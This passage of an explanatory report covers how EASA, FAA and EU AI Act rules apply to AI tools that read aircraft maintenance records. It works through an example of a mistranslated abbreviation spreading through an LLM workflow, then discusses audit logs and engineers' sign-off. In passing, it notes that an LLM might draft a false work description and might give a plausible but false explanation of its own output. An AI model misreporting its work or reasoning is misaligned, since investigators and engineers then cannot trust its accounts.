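| Who receives a copy of the release | Owner or operator | Operator or customer, who also receives detailed records |

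EASA has proposed changes to the regulation that contains Part-145 in *NPA 2025-12* (2025), but describes them as corrections, clarifications and simplifications.

Under both systems, responsibility depends heavily on what the software is for. If an LLM drafts "replaced brake line" when the mechanic only tightened a fitting, the mechanic who signs the draft has signed a false description. But if a module later files a correct entry under the wrong fault code, the mechanic's signature does not cover that code, and the mechanic may never see it. An airline might still use the codes to decide which aircraft to inspect, so it needs its own sign-off for them, which aviation law does not provide.

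### EASA's proposals and its levels of AI

Neither EASA nor the FAA seems to have a binding rule in December 2026 that deals specifically with AI for reading maintenance text on the ground. The relevant documents differ a lot in legal force:

| Document | Status |
| --- | --- |
| US Parts 43 and 145, EU Part-145 | Binding, with no special provisions for AI in the rules on signing |
| EU AI Act's provisions on aviation | Binding on the European Commission when it writes aviation rules |
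| EASA's NPA 2025-07 on AI trustworthiness | Proposal |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Strategy |

EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. It expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded by September. A second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

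In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

| Level | EASA's description, shortened | Possible use on maintenance text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Automated information analysis with no direct user and no link to decisions | Counting how often each abbreviation occurs |
| 1 | Assistance to a person | Suggesting a fault code to an engineer |
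| 2 | Automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Filing the code while an engineer supervises |
| 3 | Automated operation with limited or no real-time human intervention | Filing codes with nobody watching |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because EASA does not classify tools for reading work orders. NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them (Levels 1 and 2). The concept paper adds Level 3. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

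EASA writes that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, an organisation that relies on the output for safety-related work should qualify the tool, more strictly where the risk is higher.

This gives a company a reason to describe every sign-off as independent verification. An engineer who reads the mechanic's words and chooses a code before seeing the module's answer is clearly verifying it independently, but it is much less clear that an engineer who clicks "accept" on a suggested code is doing so. EASA warns in its own paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

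A verifiable module should be easier to qualify than a planner, so an organisation could qualify its modules and have an engineer independently verify whatever the planner writes. EASA's passage sets out an approach rather than a rule, so the organisation would have to ask its authority whether this is acceptable.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, mainly covers AI in aircraft and in related systems for inflight operations. It recommends that developers use existing aviation safety requirements where these are adequate and start with lower-risk applications. A program that reads work orders in an office is outside its main scope, though the program's mistakes could affect an aircraft.

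The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's control, from "learning" AI, which adapts while in use. The distinction is useful for maintenance text too. A workflow might use a frozen LLM but add every correction by an engineer to a dictionary or to the examples in its prompt. The workflow would then behave differently from the version that engineers tested. A company could avoid this by collecting the corrections, testing them together and releasing them as a numbered version.

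More recent US work also focuses on flight. A government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates ways of verifying AI for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance. The FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but it covers aircraft certification and might not show a policy on maintenance records. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reported in November that the FAA was exploring AI for its own certification projects. This does not give repair stations any new rules.

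### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. In aviation, these requirements take effect mostly through aviation law. The Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this duty in July 2026. According to a commentary with the text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation now contain it. The change leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

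A tool that reads old work orders is not part of the aircraft, so it is probably not a safety component. This is less certain if an airline relies on the tool alone to decide which aircraft to inspect, because a misread record could then leave an aircraft flying with a dangerous fault.

A maintenance organisation's duties under Part-145 already apply, whatever software it uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products. But the organisation would mostly encounter those requirements through EASA's specifications, which have their own timetable.

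### What the log has to contain

An investigator who wants to know why a workflow gave a wrong answer needs much more than the signed entry. For example, a mechanic might find a cracked bracket during a check and drill a small hole at the tip of the crack to stop it growing. The approved instructions allow this for a limited time, so the mechanic postpones the permanent repair and writes "crk at brkt, stop drld, rpr c/f", where "c/f" means "carried forward".

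The site dictionary expands "c/f" to "checked and fitted", using an entry from another department. The status module receives "repair checked and fitted" and returns "repaired" with a score of 0.94. The planner writes "bracket crack repaired" in a summary for the engineer preparing the next check. The engineer accepts it and leaves the bracket off the task list.

To reconstruct this, the log would have to contain the following:

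| Item | What the investigator would find |
| --- | --- |
| Record as read | The mechanic's exact words and, for a scanned page, the image |
| Versions | The dictionary, module, rules, LLM and prompts in use that day |
| Planner calls | The order of the calls and the exact text sent to each module |
| Module outputs | "Checked and fitted", then "repaired" with 0.94 |
| Checks | Every check that ran, its data and its verdict |
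| Overrides | Any changed value, the value before it, and who or what changed it |
| Reviewer's action | What was on the screen, when the engineer opened and accepted it, and any edits |

The investigator can now check the steps in order for the first one that received correct input and produced wrong output. That step is the dictionary, which expanded the mechanic's correct words wrongly. To confirm that the fault started there, the investigator changes the text to "repair carried forward" and runs the stored version of the module again. It returns "repair outstanding", so the module works properly when given the right words.

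If one LLM had read the original note and written the summary in a single step, the investigator could have compared only the note and the summary. Running the LLM again might have given a different answer, and asking it why it wrote "repaired" might have produced a plausible but false explanation. Dividing the work into modules makes the error much easier to find, provided that the log includes the intermediate text. If the log had contained only the final label and its score, the status module would have seemed to be at fault, and the team might have wasted weeks retraining it.

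The first wrong step is not the only thing that needs fixing. A deterministic check against the airline's list of postponed repairs would have found the bracket there and rejected "repaired", but the log shows that no such check ran. Other records may contain the same abbreviation, so the airline can also use the stored dictionary version to identify which summaries to review.

Some of this evidence is easy to lose. A provider may withdraw a hosted LLM, so the company should store the model's outputs as well as its version number. The company also needs the parts register and the list of postponed repairs as they stood that day. The reviewer's name is good evidence only if the system required a login, and Plant Memory's web application does not require one. If the bracket fails in the fourth year, a log that the company kept for only two or three years will be gone.

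### Why a complete log does not settle responsibility

Even with all this information, people could disagree about who should answer for the missed bracket. Someone added the wrong meaning of "c/f" for another department. The supplier may never have tested the dictionary on this airline's records. A manager decided how many summaries the engineer had to approve in an hour, and the engineer accepted one without comparing it with the mechanic's note.

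The log establishes most of these events, but not each person's duties. Those depend on the law, contracts, procedures and what each person could reasonably have known. If the supplier had told the airline to test every dictionary entry, the airline would have a weaker complaint than if the supplier had promised that the dictionary was ready to use, but the log would not normally include either statement.

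The maintenance signature does not show who is responsible either. The mechanic stopped the crack as the instructions allowed, described the work correctly and signed for it. The mistake arose later, when the airline prepared the next check, so it would be wrong to blame the mechanic for being the last to sign.

According to the FAA's roadmap, AI "is not accountable for anything", and those who design and maintain it must answer for it unless the law gives that duty to someone else. "Maintain" here means maintaining the AI, not the aircraft. An airline that edits its own dictionary could be both a user and a maintainer of the workflow, and the roadmap does not say how to divide responsibility between the airline and the original supplier. EASA's paper leaves regulators to answer the related question of who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation.

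A company can prevent some of these disputes by naming an owner for the dictionary, each module, the planner's instructions and the stored codes before the workflow goes into service. Each owner should be able to change or stop the part they own. Otherwise, the engineer is likely to get most of the blame, even if the company allowed only a few seconds for the review, because the engineer's acceptance is the last log entry with a person's name on it.

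### Whether sign-off catches errors when time is short

No published experiment seems to have measured how many wrong AI-generated codes or summaries certifying staff catch under a deadline. The closest evidence is an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which online workers caught most of the spelling errors in an AI's figures but fewer than a third of the errors that required them to apply a definition. The mistake with "c/f" is more like a definition error. The summary "bracket crack repaired" looks normal, so to catch the mistake the engineer has to read the original and know what "c/f" means there.

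An aircraft engineer should be better than an online worker at correcting a machine's answers, but may still miss errors. Practitioners in the DiagnosticIQ study answered fewer than half of the maintenance questions correctly. They were not correcting a machine's answers, so a company would still have to measure how many errors its own engineers catch at sign-off.

The time available could affect how many errors an engineer catches. In a rough example, an engineer has one hour to approve 60 summaries, six of which are wrong. We assume that a full comparison with the original record takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a 30-second look catches 30%. To get through all 60 summaries in the hour, the engineer can fully compare only 20 and must give the other 40 a quick look.

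| How the engineer spends the time | Errors expected in the 20 full comparisons | Errors caught in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full comparisons chosen at random | 2 | 2.8 of 6 |
| Doubtful summaries compared first | 4 | 3.8 of 6 |
| Two hours, with a full comparison of all 60 | Not applicable | 4.8 of 6 |

Reviewing doubtful summaries first helps, but the bracket summary would probably get only a quick look because the module gave its label a score of 0.94. An extra hour of review catches one more error on average than the better one-hour arrangement. Whether that justifies the extra time depends on the errors, since a missed crack may be too urgent to wait, unlike a misspelt action.

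The company could measure the real rates by planting errors in copies of old summaries and giving them to its own engineers. One group would have the usual time and another twice as long. The errors should resemble those the workflow makes. The test should also count how many correct summaries the engineers change. If one summary in ten contains an error in the test, compared with one in 200 at work, the engineers will probably be more alert in the test, so the result may be too optimistic.

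The order in which the screen shows the mechanic's note and the summary might also matter. The engineer could read the note and state whether the repair is outstanding before seeing the summary. This takes longer, but the engineer's answer would be independent of the machine's, which is close to what EASA asks for when an organisation wants to use an unqualified tool. For a large archive, the company could use this method only for cracks, flight controls and other dangerous subjects, and for a random sample of the rest.

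### A log reader launched in November 2026

Companies already sell or give away tools that read maintenance logs. AIN (2026), a business aviation news service, reported on 25 November that the aircraft broker Aerista had launched PlaneFacts for people buying used aircraft, having developed it after forming a partnership with the AI company Aviox. The software reads printed and handwritten logs, interprets technicians' shorthand, and organises the maintenance history, starting with a one-page summary. It can also show a translation beside the original language. Aerista offers the review free on selected listings.

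Aerista points out that a US buyer could now consider an aircraft in Germany without paying to translate years of records, and that buyers can see whether the same fault keeps returning. Mechanics doing pre-sale inspections could spend more time on the aircraft and less on reconstructing its history.

AIN's report has no accuracy figures and does not mention anyone checking the software's readings before a buyer sees them. The inspecting mechanic might find a mistake, but the time saving Aerista describes comes from the mechanic reading less of the history. If PlaneFacts turned "rpr c/f" into "repair checked and fitted", the mechanic might not look at the bracket. The side-by-side layout would help a mechanic who went back to the original words, and a buyer could ask the mechanic to do so for every entry about a crack, a postponed repair or a recurring fault.
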